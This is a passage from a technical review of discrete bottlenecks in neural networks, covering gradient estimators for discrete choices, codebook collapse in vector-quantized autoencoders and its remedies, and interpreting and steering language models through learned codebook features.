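| Autoencoder, 4 variables with 8 options | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Network of logic gates, 16 gate types | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The method beat three older straight-through variants on all three tasks. In the clothing network, it left 11% of units with negligible gradients at the end of training, compared with 47% for the softmax version and 60% for straight-through Gumbel-softmax. The autoencoder effectively used about 7.9 of its 8 options per variable when trained with the method, but few when trained with the older variants.

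The comparison has some weaknesses. Shah and colleagues didn't include ReinMax. Searching over two temperatures also gives more chances to find a good setting than the ordinary softmax version has, since that version is the special case where the two are equal. They also report that none of the older variants converged reliably on the autoencoder, but Liu and colleagues, and also Wang and Bui, got steady results when they trained autoencoders of the same size with two of those variants. This may be because their autoencoders had a loss term that rewards random choices.

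Dividing every score by the forward temperature sets that temperature to 1, so apart from the scale of the scores, only the ratio of the two temperatures matters. The best ratios in the table are 7, 0.25 and 20. Liu and colleagues, who varied only the backward temperature, found 1.3 best for their small autoencoder. These values differ so widely that a good setting for one task is a poor guide to another.

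*Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (January 2026) turns the choice into several smooth steps, all of which backpropagation can pass through. A diffusion model produces data by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. It normally needs a trained network to guess the clean result, but for a choice among options there is an exact formula. If a noisy vector x is the clean choice scaled by α plus noise scaled by σ, the best guess is softmax(θ + αx/σ²). With only one step, x carries no information about the choice, so the guess is softmax(θ) and the method reduces to the straight-through estimator. If the last step starts from very little noise, the slopes almost vanish, similar to Gumbel-softmax at a low temperature.

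The paper's main experiments use its method, ReDGE, to adjust the choice probabilities of trained generators. One generator solved about 1% of 1,000 Sudoku puzzles unaided. When ReDGE guided it with a penalty for repeated and missing digits, it solved 89%. The best older estimators reached the mid-80s, and the straight-through estimator did much worse. The penalty is quadratic, so ReinMax has no bias on it. When the penalty was optimized without the generator, however, ReDGE did worse than the best estimators. Another experiment aimed to match images to a text prompt, with each image made of 576 codes from a codebook of 16,384. ReDGE and the straight-through estimator did about equally well on this task, and both clearly beat ReinMax.

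### Measuring bias and noise on a small copy

Rankings change so much between tasks that the estimators are worth measuring on the network one wants to train. The following procedure combines the checks of Liu and colleagues with those of Wang and Bui.

1. Shrink the bottleneck until the network can run every combination of codes, and keep the rest as similar as possible.
2. Train the copy and save it regularly. Wang and Bui saved theirs every five epochs up to epoch 50.
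3. At each saved point, fix the parameters and a batch of inputs. Run every combination for every input, and add up L(code) × ∂P(code)/∂θ to get the exact gradient G. With 4,096 combinations and 100 images, this means 409,600 runs of the second half of the network.
4. Draw about 1,000 estimates from each estimator on the same batch, and compute their average m and their scatter.
5. Compare the direction of m with that of G through the cosine of the angle between them, m·G/(‖m‖‖G‖). It is 1 if they point the same way and negative if they point more against each other than along. Compare the lengths too, because the cosine ignores them.

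The average of 1,024 estimates has 1/32 of the scatter of a single one, so even an unbiased estimator will score slightly below 1. Including REINFORCE with a good baseline, which is unbiased, shows how much of the shortfall is due to noise. Repeating the test on copies trained with different estimators also helps, since each estimator leads to different parameters. Wang and Bui measured all their estimators along a training run that used ReinMax. In that run, ReinMax had the least bias and the most noise of its family, ReinMax-Rao had the reverse, and ReinMax-CV fell between them.

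Bias and noise combine in the mean squared error. For an average of N draws it is

bias² + variance/N.

In the one-bit problem at p = 0.2, the mean squared error of an average over N draws is 0.0092 + 0.0164/N for the straight-through estimator and 0.0449/N for ReinMax. The straight-through estimator therefore has the smaller error for up to three draws, and ReinMax for four or more. But even with one draw per step, where its error is smaller, the straight-through estimator pushes p the wrong way on average. This bias accumulates over many small steps, while the noise partly cancels out, so a low error in single estimates is not enough reason to choose a biased estimator.

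### Does bias matter if the direction is useful?

*Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* argues that training needs only a useful direction of descent, not an unbiased gradient. The paper's largest example, a simulated network of genes with 203,796 parameters, classified 98.4% of handwritten digits correctly after training with straight-through Gumbel-softmax. For the first 16 of 80 epochs, training needed smooth choices in the forward pass to get across flat regions of the loss.

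Sornwanee (2026), in *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective*, counters that the bias is especially harmful when the loss exists only for discrete inputs. A person's rating of a finished design is one such loss, because nobody can rate a design that is 40% one option and 60% another. Sornwanee offers an unbiased estimator that evaluates the loss once per draw. It adds noise to each bit's score, rounds the result to 0 or 1, and multiplies the loss by one weight per bit. Ordinary backpropagation misses the jump in the loss when a bit flips. Each weight falls to zero at its bit's rounding threshold, which removes the jump from the weighted loss. However, the weights also add noise. Each averages 1 but varies from draw to draw, so the variance of their product grows exponentially with the number of bits.

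The two positions largely concern different problems. In a neural network, the layers after the bottleneck give the loss a slope at every code, and that slope often provides some information about the loss at neighbouring codes. A loss known only at the codes has no slope, and any smooth formula fitted through its values may have arbitrary slopes.

The evidence for neural networks is mixed. The straight-through estimator's bias probably explains much of its 10-point deficit in the autoencoders, but the estimator beat ReinMax on the image task. Liu and colleagues found that ReinMax did better with small batches, many variables or complicated losses, and that REINFORCE and RODEO did better on simple problems with large batches. They attribute this to the information each method uses, since REINFORCE uses one number per run, the loss, while ReinMax uses a slope for every option. A sensible default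 is to try ReinMax alongside the straight-through estimator, since they take the same amount of compute, and to use an unbiased method when the bottleneck is small or the loss has no meaningful slope.

### Better gradients and readable codes

These experiments measure loss, accuracy, puzzles solved or the number of codes in use. None tests whether a better estimator produces codes that people can interpret more easily. Shah and colleagues list interpretability among the reasons for using discrete representations, but don't examine what their codes represent.

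An estimator that brings more codes into use could make the codes easier to interpret, if the network gives separate features separate codes, or harder, if the network lowers the loss by packing several unrelated features into each code. To find out which happens, researchers would have to train the same network several times with each estimator and stop the runs at similar losses. People who don't know which estimator was used would then have to label the codes and test those labels on new inputs.

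## Keeping the codes in use

The gradient estimators described so far are used to train the layers before the bottleneck, but the vectors in a learned codebook must be trained too. In many networks, most of these vectors stop being updated early in training and never represent anything again, a failure known as codebook collapse.

### How a codebook learns

The standard training method comes from the VQ-VAE, an autoencoder introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017). An encoder turns the input x into a vector z, a lookup replaces z with the nearest code vector e, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from e. The training loss has three terms.

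| Term | Formula | What it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss | usually ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the rebuilt input | the decoder and the encoder |
| Codebook loss | ‖sg(z) − e‖² | the chosen code |
| Commitment loss | β‖z − sg(e)‖² | the encoder |

The lookup passes z + sg(e − z) to the decoder, where z is the encoder's output, e is the code and sg is the stop-gradient. The decoder's gradient therefore goes straight to z. The code is inside the stop-gradient and gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it needs a separate loss to pull it towards z. The commitment loss pulls z towards the code. *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019) reports that without this loss, training can diverge because the encoder's outputs grow without limit. Van den Oord and colleagues set the commitment loss's weight, β, to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1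 to 2 gave similar results.

For example, let z = (0.8, 0.4), and let the codes be e₁ = (1, 1), e₂ = (−1, 0) and e₃ = (0, −1). The squared distances from z are 0.40, 3.40 and 2.60, so the lookup picks e₁. Suppose the decoder returns a gradient of (0.6, 0.2) at e₁.

| Vector | Gradient | After a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| z | (0.6, 0.2) + 2β(z − e₁) = (0.5, −0.1) | (0.75, 0.41) |
| e₁ | 2(e₁ − z) = (0.4, 1.2) | (0.96, 0.88) |
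| e₂ | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| e₃ | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |

Training can move z only by changing the encoder's parameters, so z moves roughly as shown. The two codes that the lookup didn't choose don't move.

Many networks replace the codebook loss with moving averages. Each code keeps a running count N of the vectors assigned to it and a running sum m of those vectors. If a batch assigns n vectors to the code, the update is

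N ← γN + (1 − γ)n, m ← γm + (1 − γ)Σz, e = m/N,

with γ around 0.99. This doesn't help a code that receives no vectors, because N and m then shrink by the same factor and e stays put. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator*, point out that a simple moving average is equivalent to plain gradient descent on the codebook loss.

### How collapse feeds itself

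Suppose the encoder maps a second input to (−0.2, 0.1), where the nearest code is e₂. Training on the first input also moves the second input's encoding, because both inputs pass through the same parameters, but e₂ remains at (−1, 0). After some steps the second encoding may have reached (0.3, 0.4), where e₁ is nearest. If e₂ is not the nearest code for any other input, it gets no more updates and is dead. e₁ then settles somewhere between the two encodings and fits neither well.

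Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *NSVQ*, describe how this can turn into a loop:

1. The encoder drifts, so the same inputs produce different vectors as training goes on.
2. Codes that receive few vectors lag behind, lose them to other codes and die.
3. The surviving codes lie further from the vectors they replace, so the quantization error, ‖e − z‖², grows.
4. The straight-through estimator takes the slope of the loss at e and applies it at z. The further apart the two are, the worse this approximation becomes, and the encoder drifts more.

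The error in the encoder's gradient is approximately JᵀH(e − z), where J describes how z depends on the encoder's parameters and H describes how quickly the slope of the loss changes around z.

This formula treats the slope at z as the correct one, which is questionable. In *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024) tried giving the encoder that slope, once with a correction for curvature and once exactly, by running the decoder a second time on z. Both versions performed poorly. The researchers suggest that the encoder was then being trained for an ordinary autoencoder while the decoder was being trained on codes. A growing gap between the two slopes may still indicate a problem, but closing it is not a goal in itself.

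The loop can also end. Huh and colleagues saw the gradient gap spike during collapse and then shrink towards zero, because the encoder learned to produce vectors close to the few remaining codes.

### Three diagnoses

Researchers disagree about what starts the collapse. Huh and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between the codebook and the encoder's outputs. The codebook loss includes only the code nearest each output, so it doesn't move a code that is far from every output. *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) calls the encoder's constant movement the fundamental cause. Four months later, the same group's *NSVQ* called that movement a key driver and also cited the feedback loop.

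| Account | What goes wrong | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues, 2023 | Codes and encoder outputs separate, and the loss ignores the stranded codes | Shifting all codes together raised code use and accuracy |
| Lu and colleagues, February 2026 | The encoder moves, and unselected codes can't follow | Larger batches, which update more codes per step, gave better images |
| Lu and colleagues, June 2026 | The same, made worse by growing quantization error | A faster encoder caused collapse unless the codes could follow |

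The three accounts overlap. In all of them, the encoder changes while unselected codes do not, and Huh and colleagues had already linked the quantization error to worse gradients.

The June test gives the best evidence on why codes fall out of use. It multiplied the encoder's learning rate by factors from 0.1 to 10. In an unprotected network, faster encoders drifted more, code use collapsed and the reconstructed images degraded badly. The test then repeated the runs with two protections. One updated the codes near each vector as well as the chosen code, and the other replaced dead codes. Drift still increased, but code use and image quality barely changed, so a fast encoder does not cause collapse by itself.

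A second experiment started from a fully trained autoencoder and placed the codes with k-means, a clustering method that puts each code at the centre of a group of vectors. Code use still fell once training resumed, so a bad starting position can't be the whole explanation. But it does matter, because in an image classifier that Huh and colleagues trained without any remedy, 81% of codes were active after a k-means start and 7% after a random one.

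These tests don't settle the question. Replacing dead codes works regardless of why they died, so the protected runs can't show that drift is the usual cause. The results reported for the batch-size test cover image quality but not code use. Neither paper separately tests whether quantization error leads to more drift.

### Restarting codes, or moving them all

The simplest remedy is to move a dead code onto a current encoder output. Huh and colleagues did this in a 1,024-code classifier whenever a code had gone unused for 20 training steps. With random initialization, this raised the share of active codes from 7% to almost 100%, and accuracy from 59.3% to 68.6%. Choosing codes at random, with closer ones more likely, raised the active share to only 16%. Refitting the whole codebook with k-means at every epoch kept 99% of codes active, but with k-means initialization the final accuracy was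 63.7%, below the 67.0% reached without any remedy. Each refit forced the rest of the network to readjust, and late in training the learning rate was too low for that.

Another approach keeps the unselected codes moving so that they don't die in the first place. Huh and colleagues wrote each code as

eᵢ = μ + σ × sᵢ,

where all codes share μ and σ and only sᵢ belongs to a single code. In the worked example, the gradient for e₁ would also move μ by (−0.04, −0.12), and e₂ and e₃ would shift by the same amount. SimVQ, a later method, multiplies a fixed random codebook by one learned matrix, so that every update changes every code.

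Chang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Training for Vector-Quantized Networks with 100% Codebook Utilization*, found that the single matrix got all the codes used when there were about 16,000, but that use dropped sharply when they lowered the learning rate during training, as engineers usually do. They replaced the matrix with a small transformer that compresses groups of codes, lets the groups exchange information and expands them again. This kept all the codes in use even when there were 262,000. After training, you only need the finished codebook and can discard the transformer.

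### The rotation trick and DiVeQ

Fifty and colleagues put part of the blame on the straight-through estimator, which gives the same gradient to every vector assigned to a code, however far away it is. Their rotation trick treats the lookup as a rotation and a stretch that carry z onto e:

passed on = sg[(‖e‖/‖z‖) R] z,

where R is the rotation. The result is still exactly e, so the forward pass doesn't change. In the backward pass, the gradient goes through the same rotation and stretch, which keeps its angle to z equal to its angle to e. In the worked example, z receives (1.0, 0.0) instead of the straight-through gradient of (0.6, 0.2). Another vector with the same code would receive something different. Vectors that share a code can therefore move apart, which may bring new codes into use, or together, which lowers the quantization error.

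When Fifty and colleagues applied the trick to an image model trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, code use rose from 2% to 27% and quantization error fell by two orders of magnitude. In a later benchmark, *Pushing Toward the Simplex Vertices*, Morita (2026) trained ImageNet autoencoders in three configurations and did not reproduce the gain in code use. Each cell gives the share of codes used and the reconstruction error.

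| Method | 1,024 codes, 32 dimensions | 8,196 codes, 3 dimensions | 8,196 codes, 64 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 4.5%, 0.108 | 100%, 0.045 | 1.7%, 0.067 |
| Rotation trick | 3.1%, 0.123 | 78.8%, 0.046 | 0.2%, 0.077 |
| SimVQ | 100%, 0.091 | 100%, 0.046 | 100%, 0.045 |

When the lookup compared directions instead of distances, the rotation trick used more codes than the straight-through estimator in two of three configurations and slightly fewer in the third. Its benefit seems to depend on the rest of the set-up. The rotation trick also sends no gradient to unselected codes.

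DiVeQ, from Vali, Bäckström and Solin (2025), in *DiVeQ*, lets the reconstruction loss train the codes directly. It writes the lookup as a step from z towards the code,

passed on = z + ‖e − z‖ × sg[direction from z to e],

with a very small amount of noise in the direction. Only the length of the step has a gradient. If we ignore the noise, this splits the decoder's gradient in two: the part along the line from z to e goes to the code, and the rest goes to the encoder. In the worked example, e₁ receives (0.12, 0.36) and z receives (0.48, −0.16). The codebook and commitment losses are no longer necessary.

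DiVeQ still doesn't update unselected codes, so Vali and colleagues combined it with dead-code replacement, which they also used with the rival methods. DiVeQ compressed images better than those methods. At generating faces, it scored better than the straight-through estimator with 256 codes (5.9 against 6.6, where lower is better) but worse with 4,096 codes (7.7 against 6.7).

A variant called SF-DiVeQ keeps every code in use without replacing any, by joining the codes into a chain of line segments and mapping each vector to a point on one of them, both during and after training. The point can lie anywhere along its segment, so the output is no longer strictly discrete, and someone who read only the codes would miss some of the information.

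### Full use at 65,000 codes

*NSVQ* compares several methods on ImageNet, each with about 65,000 codes. FID measures how far the statistics of the rebuilt images are from those of the originals, so lower is better.

| Method | Codes used | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lookup, 128 dimensions | 1.4% | 3.74 |
| Moving averages | 4.5% | 3.23 |
| Finite scalar quantization | 100% | 2.80 |
| Lookup after compressing vectors to 8 dimensions | 100% | 2.63 |
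| Chang and colleagues' transformer | 100% | 2.43 |
| SimVQ | 100% | 2.39 |
| *NSVQ* | 100% | 2.10 |

Finite scalar quantization avoids collapse because its rounding levels are fixed and it has no learned code vectors that could fall out of use. It is a good choice for avoiding this training problem, but the better-trained codebooks perform better here, as they did in Fang and colleagues' comparison.

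The best-performing method updates nearby codes along with the chosen one. This change alone raised code use from 1.4% to 99.1% and cut FID from 3.74 to 2.58. Also replacing dead codes lowered FID to 2.24. Freezing the encoder once the commitment loss had stopped falling for ten epochs, then training only the codebook and decoder, lowered it further to 2.10. Lu and colleagues ran this comparison to support their own method. Nearly all the methods in it use every code, so the remaining differences must have other causes.

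### What to monitor

The share of codes used counts every code that the lookup picks at least once on a set of test inputs. It is easy to compute but ignores how often each code appears. Perplexity takes this into account. If pᵢ is the share of vectors that go to code i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ and perplexity = 2^H.

If four codes receive 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the vectors, the entropy is H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits, and the perplexity is 2^1.75 ≈ 3.4. The codebook is about as varied as one with 3.4 equally common codes. If one code out of 1,000 receives 90% of the vectors and the other 999 share the rest equally, the share of codes used is 100%, but the perplexity is only about 2.8.

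Quantization error measures how closely the codes match the encoder's outputs, but it also depends on scale. Shrinking every output and code tenfold cuts the squared error a hundredfold without changing which code each output is assigned, so it is better to divide the error by the variance of the outputs. The error can also be low after a collapse, once the encoder has learned to produce outputs close to the few codes still in use, so low error together with low perplexity is a warning sign of collapse.

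High perplexity doesn't guarantee a good network either. In one of Huh and colleagues' comparisons, restarting dead codes gave a perplexity of 335 and an accuracy of 68.1%, while the shared μ and σ gave a perplexity of 300 and an accuracy of 70.4%. Morita found a more extreme case in networks trained on smooth blends of codes, with a loss term that rewards even use on average. All 1,024 codes came into use, but the FID was 260, worse than the 102 of a straight-through network that used 4.5% of its codes. An encoder can satisfy the loss term by giving every input an almost even blend of all the codes, and a quarter of the blends were spread as widely as 910 equally weighted codes.

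All three numbers are worth tracking until training ends, because Chang and colleagues saw code use fall late in training, when the learning rate fell.

### What collapse and full use do to a reader

Unused codes are harmless if the network doesn't need them, as in Tamkin and colleagues' larger codebooks. Collapse makes interpretation harder when fewer codes survive than there are things to tell apart. If only 20 codes had survived for the 100 states in that study's artificial task, each code would have had to cover five states on average, and a label naming just one of those states would have been wrong for the others.

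Full use can cause the opposite problem by spreading one meaning over many codes. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE with 128 codes on recorded speech, then matched each code to the phoneme (a basic speech sound) it most often accompanied. There were only 41 phonemes, so either some codes went unused or at least one phoneme had four or more codes. The matches were right 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for random codes. Many codes therefore occurred with more than one phoneme, so the same codebook can split one meaning over several codes and mix several meanings in one code. Van den Oord and colleagues note that part of the mismatch may arise because the meaning of some codes depends on the codes before them.

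Some remedies make splitting more likely. *NSVQ* replaces a dead code with a copy of an active one plus a tiny random change. The two codes therefore start with nearly the same meaning, and training may not separate them. Huh and colleagues warn that high perplexity on a task that needs few codes indicates redundancy.

One meaning split across several codes is probably easier to fix than one code with several meanings. A reader can swap two suspected synonyms, check that the output stays the same and give them one label, but can't tell from a code alone which of its meanings applies. Splitting still leaves more codes to read, and switching off one code may do little if its synonyms remain.

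The comparisons above measure code use, accuracy and the quality of images or speech, so they don't show which effect is stronger when a remedy brings more codes into use. Where the correct meanings are known, the two effects could be measured separately. Mixing is the uncertainty about the meaning given the code, and splitting is the uncertainty about the code given the meaning. A code that two phonemes share equally has 1 bit of mixing, and a phoneme spread evenly over four codes has 2 bits of splitting. These measurements are possible for speech because the codes can be checked against a list of phonemes, but there is no such list for the middle layers of a language model.

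## Reading and steering a language model through its codes

A language model's codes come with no list of correct meanings, so anyone reading them has to guess what each one stands for and then test the guess. *Codebook Features* describes a procedure for this and applies it to an artificial task and two language models.

### From a code to a tested label

Tamkin and colleagues insert codebooks into a trained transformer after its attention heads, its feedforward blocks or both. Each codebook outputs C(a), the sum of the k codes most similar to the incoming vector a. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so activations that point in the same direction produce the same codes regardless of their strength.

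They then fine-tune the network, which means training it further, on the loss

L = L_LM + MSE(C(a), sg(a)),

where L_LM penalizes poor predictions of the next token and the second term, a mean squared error, plays the part of the VQ-VAE's codebook loss. Without it, the codes can keep growing, because the cosine ignores their length, and training becomes unstable.

To label a code, researchers collect the places in many texts where it is active and look for what those places have in common. For example, a code that is active around "candle", "matches" and "lighters" may have to do with fire. The researchers then test the label by swapping codes.

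### One hundred states in 128 neurons

The artificial task uses the machine with 100 states, where the correct meanings are known. The network that Tamkin and colleagues analysed passes on one code from each head and each feedforward block. Its feedforward layers have 128 neurons each, far fewer than the 786 situations the network must distinguish, so superposition is almost unavoidable. The codes separate many of these situations. For example, one code in the third layer fires on the second digit of state 40.

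The team compared codes with neurons by treating each state's code as a detector for that state. A detector's precision is the share of its activations that occur on the right state, and its recall is the share of that state's occurrences that it detects. For each code, they searched for the neuron with the highest precision at the same recall. The codes averaged 97.1% precision, and the best neurons averaged 70.5%.

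The team then swapped codes in 500 randomly chosen cases. For example, if the machine had just reached state 40, they put in the codes for state 18 and checked whether the network now predicted the successors of 18. Swapping the feedforward codes in several layers together moved the predictions almost all the way to those for the new state. Swapping the codes in a single feedforward layer, or in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. The network evidently stores the state in several places, so someone who swapped one code and saw little change could wrongly reject a correct label.

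The best evidence for readable codes comes from this one-code network, but only 63.65% of its transitions followed the machine's rules, compared with 96.77% without codebooks. This decline is hard to see in next-digit accuracy, the usual measure of performance, which fell only from 46.4% to 45.3%. Each state has ten equally likely successors, so even a perfect network often has to guess the next digit.

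### The cost in a language model

The two language models are a one-layer model with 21 million parameters, fine-tuned on children's stories, and a 24-layer model with 410 million, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The table shows the results on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 410M, 64 codes per attention head | 2.55 | 48.4% |
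| 410M, 16 codebooks per feedforward block, 64 codes from each | 2.57 | 48.5% |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| 410M, 8 codes per attention head | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410M, 100 codes per feedforward block | 3.03 | 42.5% |

Tamkin and colleagues chose the model with eight codes per head for interpretation. Its loss of 2.74 is equivalent to choosing among about 15 equally likely tokens, compared with 11 for the original model. It is larger than the original but predicts text only about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. If each of its 384 heads has 10,000 codes of 64 numbers, the codebooks add about 246 million parameters. In a speed test, codebooks reduced the throughput of a 410M model by 69%, or by 52% with a fast search method.

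In a summary for the research organization FAR AI, Tamkin and colleagues say that next-token accuracy usually falls by less than 5%, even when the bottleneck cuts the information in a vector more than a hundredfold. This model's accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points, or 7.6% of its original value, so the claim holds here only if the 5% means percentage points. The story model degraded less, with a loss of 1.66 using eight codes per head, compared with 1.57 after ordinary fine-tuning.

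The settings that recover most of the performance are also harder to interpret. With eight codes per head, the 24 layers of 16 heads activate 3,072 codes for every token, compared with 20 in the state-machine network. With 64 codes per head, they activate 24,576, and the feedforward blocks are still continuous.

Some codes in the 410M model have clear descriptions. One fires on months that follow a preposition, another on names starting with B, and a third on units of area. Tamkin and colleagues could interpret most codes in the one-layer model but failed to interpret many in the larger one.

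### Steering by topic

To change the topic of a model's output, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some text. They then hand-picked the ones that were also often active on other texts about the same topic, and activated them at every token while the model generated text. In the milder version, each topic code replaced the active code least similar to the incoming vector. In the stronger version, copies of one topic code replaced all eight active codes in the head. The table gives the share of texts generated by the 410M model that mentioned the topic.

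| Topic | Unsteered | Topic codes added | All eight codes replaced | Heads changed in the stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 2.5% | 55% | 75% | 4 |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% | 8 |
| Movie | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% | 5 |
| Song | 20% | 32.5% | 85% | 11 |

Changing four of the 384 heads was enough to bring video games into three quarters of the texts. Given the opening "The war was fought", the unsteered model wrote about Austria-Hungary and Serbia in 1914. With the video-game codes added, it described "only the second game to deal with one-on-one battles". The topic often appeared many words into the text, where it suited the context.

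The stronger version gives the later layers a vector they never received in training, because it uses eight copies of one code, whereas the lookup always picks eight different codes. Swapping codes was supposed to avoid such unfamiliar vectors. The milder version stays closer to normal operation, but its effects on movies and songs are small. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts per condition. If so, movie mentions rose from 11 texts to 17 and song mentions from 8 to 13, differences that could easily be due to chance.

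The scoring was also crude, since it was based only on certain words. Any text with the word "game" counted as being about video games, and any text with "television" or "media" counted as being about movies.

The milder version worked better in the one-layer story model. It raised mentions of fire from 2.5% to 100%, of dragons from 2.5% to 65%, and of flowers from none to 90%. In the version of their paper published in 2024, Tamkin and colleagues also steer pronoun gender. These results show that the codes promote their topics. Showing that they do nothing else would also require measuring other changes in the text, including its quality. Tamkin and colleagues describe the steered stories as mostly grammatical but often incoherent.

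### Weak points in the comparison with neurons

For the 410M model, the team picked codes that seemed to have a simple meaning, such as "years beginning with 2", and wrote a text-search pattern for each. They then compared each code's precision in matching its pattern with that of the best neuron at the same recall. The codes' average precision was over 30% higher than the neurons'.

This procedure favours the codes, because it tests only features that a code was already known to capture. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge a possible slight bias and reply that they searched every neuron in the network for the best match. (They say there are 410 million neurons, but that is the number of parameters.) The search helps the neurons but can't remove the bias. If the team had started from neurons that looked interpretable, the codes might have done worse. A fairer test would fix the list of features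 before anyone looked at codes or neurons, as in the state machine experiment.

Single neurons are also a weak baseline, because superposition spreads features over many of them. Sparse autoencoders are designed to recover such features, and other teams were applying them to language models at about the same time. The 2023 version of *Codebook Features* discusses how the two approaches differ but doesn't compare them experimentally. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) criticizes the work for relying mainly on qualitative judgements of interpretability, and proposes a method that keeps the original architecture and its speed.

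Labelling a code also requires reading the text around the words on which it fires. Tamkin and colleagues note in a blog post that codes often fire on words near the relevant one, and they suspect that the network stores information at neighbouring positions and retrieves it through attention. In the story model, for example, a code associated with fighting fires on "the" in a sentence about characters fighting over a thread. Someone who listed only the words on which this code fires might conclude that it marks articles.

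### Fitting codes to a finished model

In a model built on codes, the later layers receive a component's codes as its output. Any information the codes omit is missing from that output, and swapping one code for another changes exactly what the rest of the network receives. But the codes describe the fine-tuned network, not the original one.

The alternative is to train a separate codebook to describe a finished model's activations without changing the model. The model keeps its full accuracy because it still runs on its continuous vectors, but this also means that details the codes miss can affect the output.

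Tamkin and colleagues inserted codebooks into the attention heads of the 410M model. With the model's other parameters frozen, next-token accuracy was 28% when they trained the codebooks only to reproduce the activations, and 31% when they trained them to predict text. Fine-tuning the whole network raised accuracy to 46%, compared with 50.5% for the original model. Codes that approximate a model's activations may therefore predict text much less accurately than the original activations do.

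*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged. It takes the vectors that the model's last layer produces for the words in a dataset and trains a small autoencoder to rebuild them from a codebook of about 400 codes. It describes each code by the words assigned to it and the average of those words' encoded vectors. When the dataset was news stories, one code covered names of baseball players and another covered names of football clubs.

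To test whether a code matters, Yu and colleagues take the vector h from which the model makes its decision and remove the code's average direction v,

h − (h·v/‖v‖²) v,

then measure how far the model's confidence in its prediction changes. They compared the codes with groups found by two clustering methods, k-means and hierarchical clustering. The codes had the largest effect in six of nine pairings of model and dataset. With RoBERTa, a model fine-tuned for each task, the three methods differed by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. With Llama 2, the codes came first on all three datasets, but the largest change was only 0.12.

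The method's clearer advantage is that it uses less memory. It needed 2.5 gigabytes for 500,000 tokens, compared with 17.5 for k-means. Hierarchical clustering needed 229 gigabytes for only 200,000 tokens.

Yu and colleagues also report larger effects from their codebook than from a sparse autoencoder, with confidence on film reviews changing by 0.30 compared with 0.06. But they fitted the codebook to texts from the task, used a ready-made sparse autoencoder, and considered only its strongest feature for each token. They reasonably treat the comparison as complementary, since it doesn't show which method describes the model better.

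These codes come from the last layer, so they show more about the result of the model's computation than about the steps that led to it. In one example, the model labelled a technology story as business, and the matching code was about corporate competition. The code is consistent with the mistake but does not explain its cause.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, try to capture some of the model's computation by using a codebook to predict a later layer's vectors from an earlier layer's. The same word can then receive different codes in different contexts. For example, "entertainment" received one code in a negative film review and another in a positive one, and the words assigned to each code came mostly from reviews with the same sentiment. But the part that predicts the later layer also receives the earlier layer's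 continuous vectors, so it can use information that the codes leave out.

In five of 12 settings, removing the selected code's direction lowered the accuracy of a separate classifier more than any rival method did. With BERT, sparse autoencoders did better on two of the three datasets. Garg and colleagues also found that setting the codes' starting positions with ordinary k-means tended to produce codes with a larger effect on the classifier, while a version of k-means that compares directions produced codes that language models judged more coherent.

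Fitted codes can also help with steering. *REAL* (2025) encodes the activations of individual attention heads as codes and trains the codes to indicate whether a target behaviour is present, in order to find the heads where an intervention will work best.

### Larger models with codebooks

The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question how codebook features behave in larger models. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) says that the memory needed for a learned dictionary in every layer has kept bottleneck designs from scaling. The paper replaces these dictionaries with a fixed, parameter-free rule and trains a model with built-in bottlenecks at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

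Much larger models have used codebooks to improve performance. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) average the vectors of every four tokens into one "concept" and learn codebooks for these concepts. The model predicts the next concept and uses it to guide its choice of tokens. They trained such models from scratch with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They also added the method to an existing Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which gained an average of 0.4 points over four benchmarks.

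*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) extends the design to a model with 8.9 billion parameters, trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. After 51% of the tokens, the model matched the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B, the smaller ordinary model it is based on. In a shorter comparison with an ordinary model of its own size, it reached nearly the same loss with 85% of the computation.

These models have codebooks but no discrete bottleneck. The larger one splits each concept vector of 4,096 numbers into 32 segments, with 128 codes for each. For each segment, it passes on an average of all 128 codes, weighted by their predicted probabilities, instead of choosing one. Each segment's weights sum to 1, so 127 of them can vary freely, and the 32 averages can carry up to 32 × 127 = 4,064 independent numbers, almost as many as the original vector. The model then adds this prediction to the tokens' continuous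 vectors, which never pass through a codebook. Reading only the most likely code in each segment could therefore miss much of what the later layers use.

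## Turning a discrete network into a state machine or a program

Codebooks inside a language model let some continuous information bypass the codes, but smaller networks can work without such bypasses. If a network's memory and inputs are entirely discrete, researchers can rewrite it as a state machine or a computer program, run that copy in the network's place, and test it on every possible input up to a given size. This is the most complete form of tracing, although the state machine or program may still be too long or too strange for a person to follow.

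### From a recurrent network to a state machine

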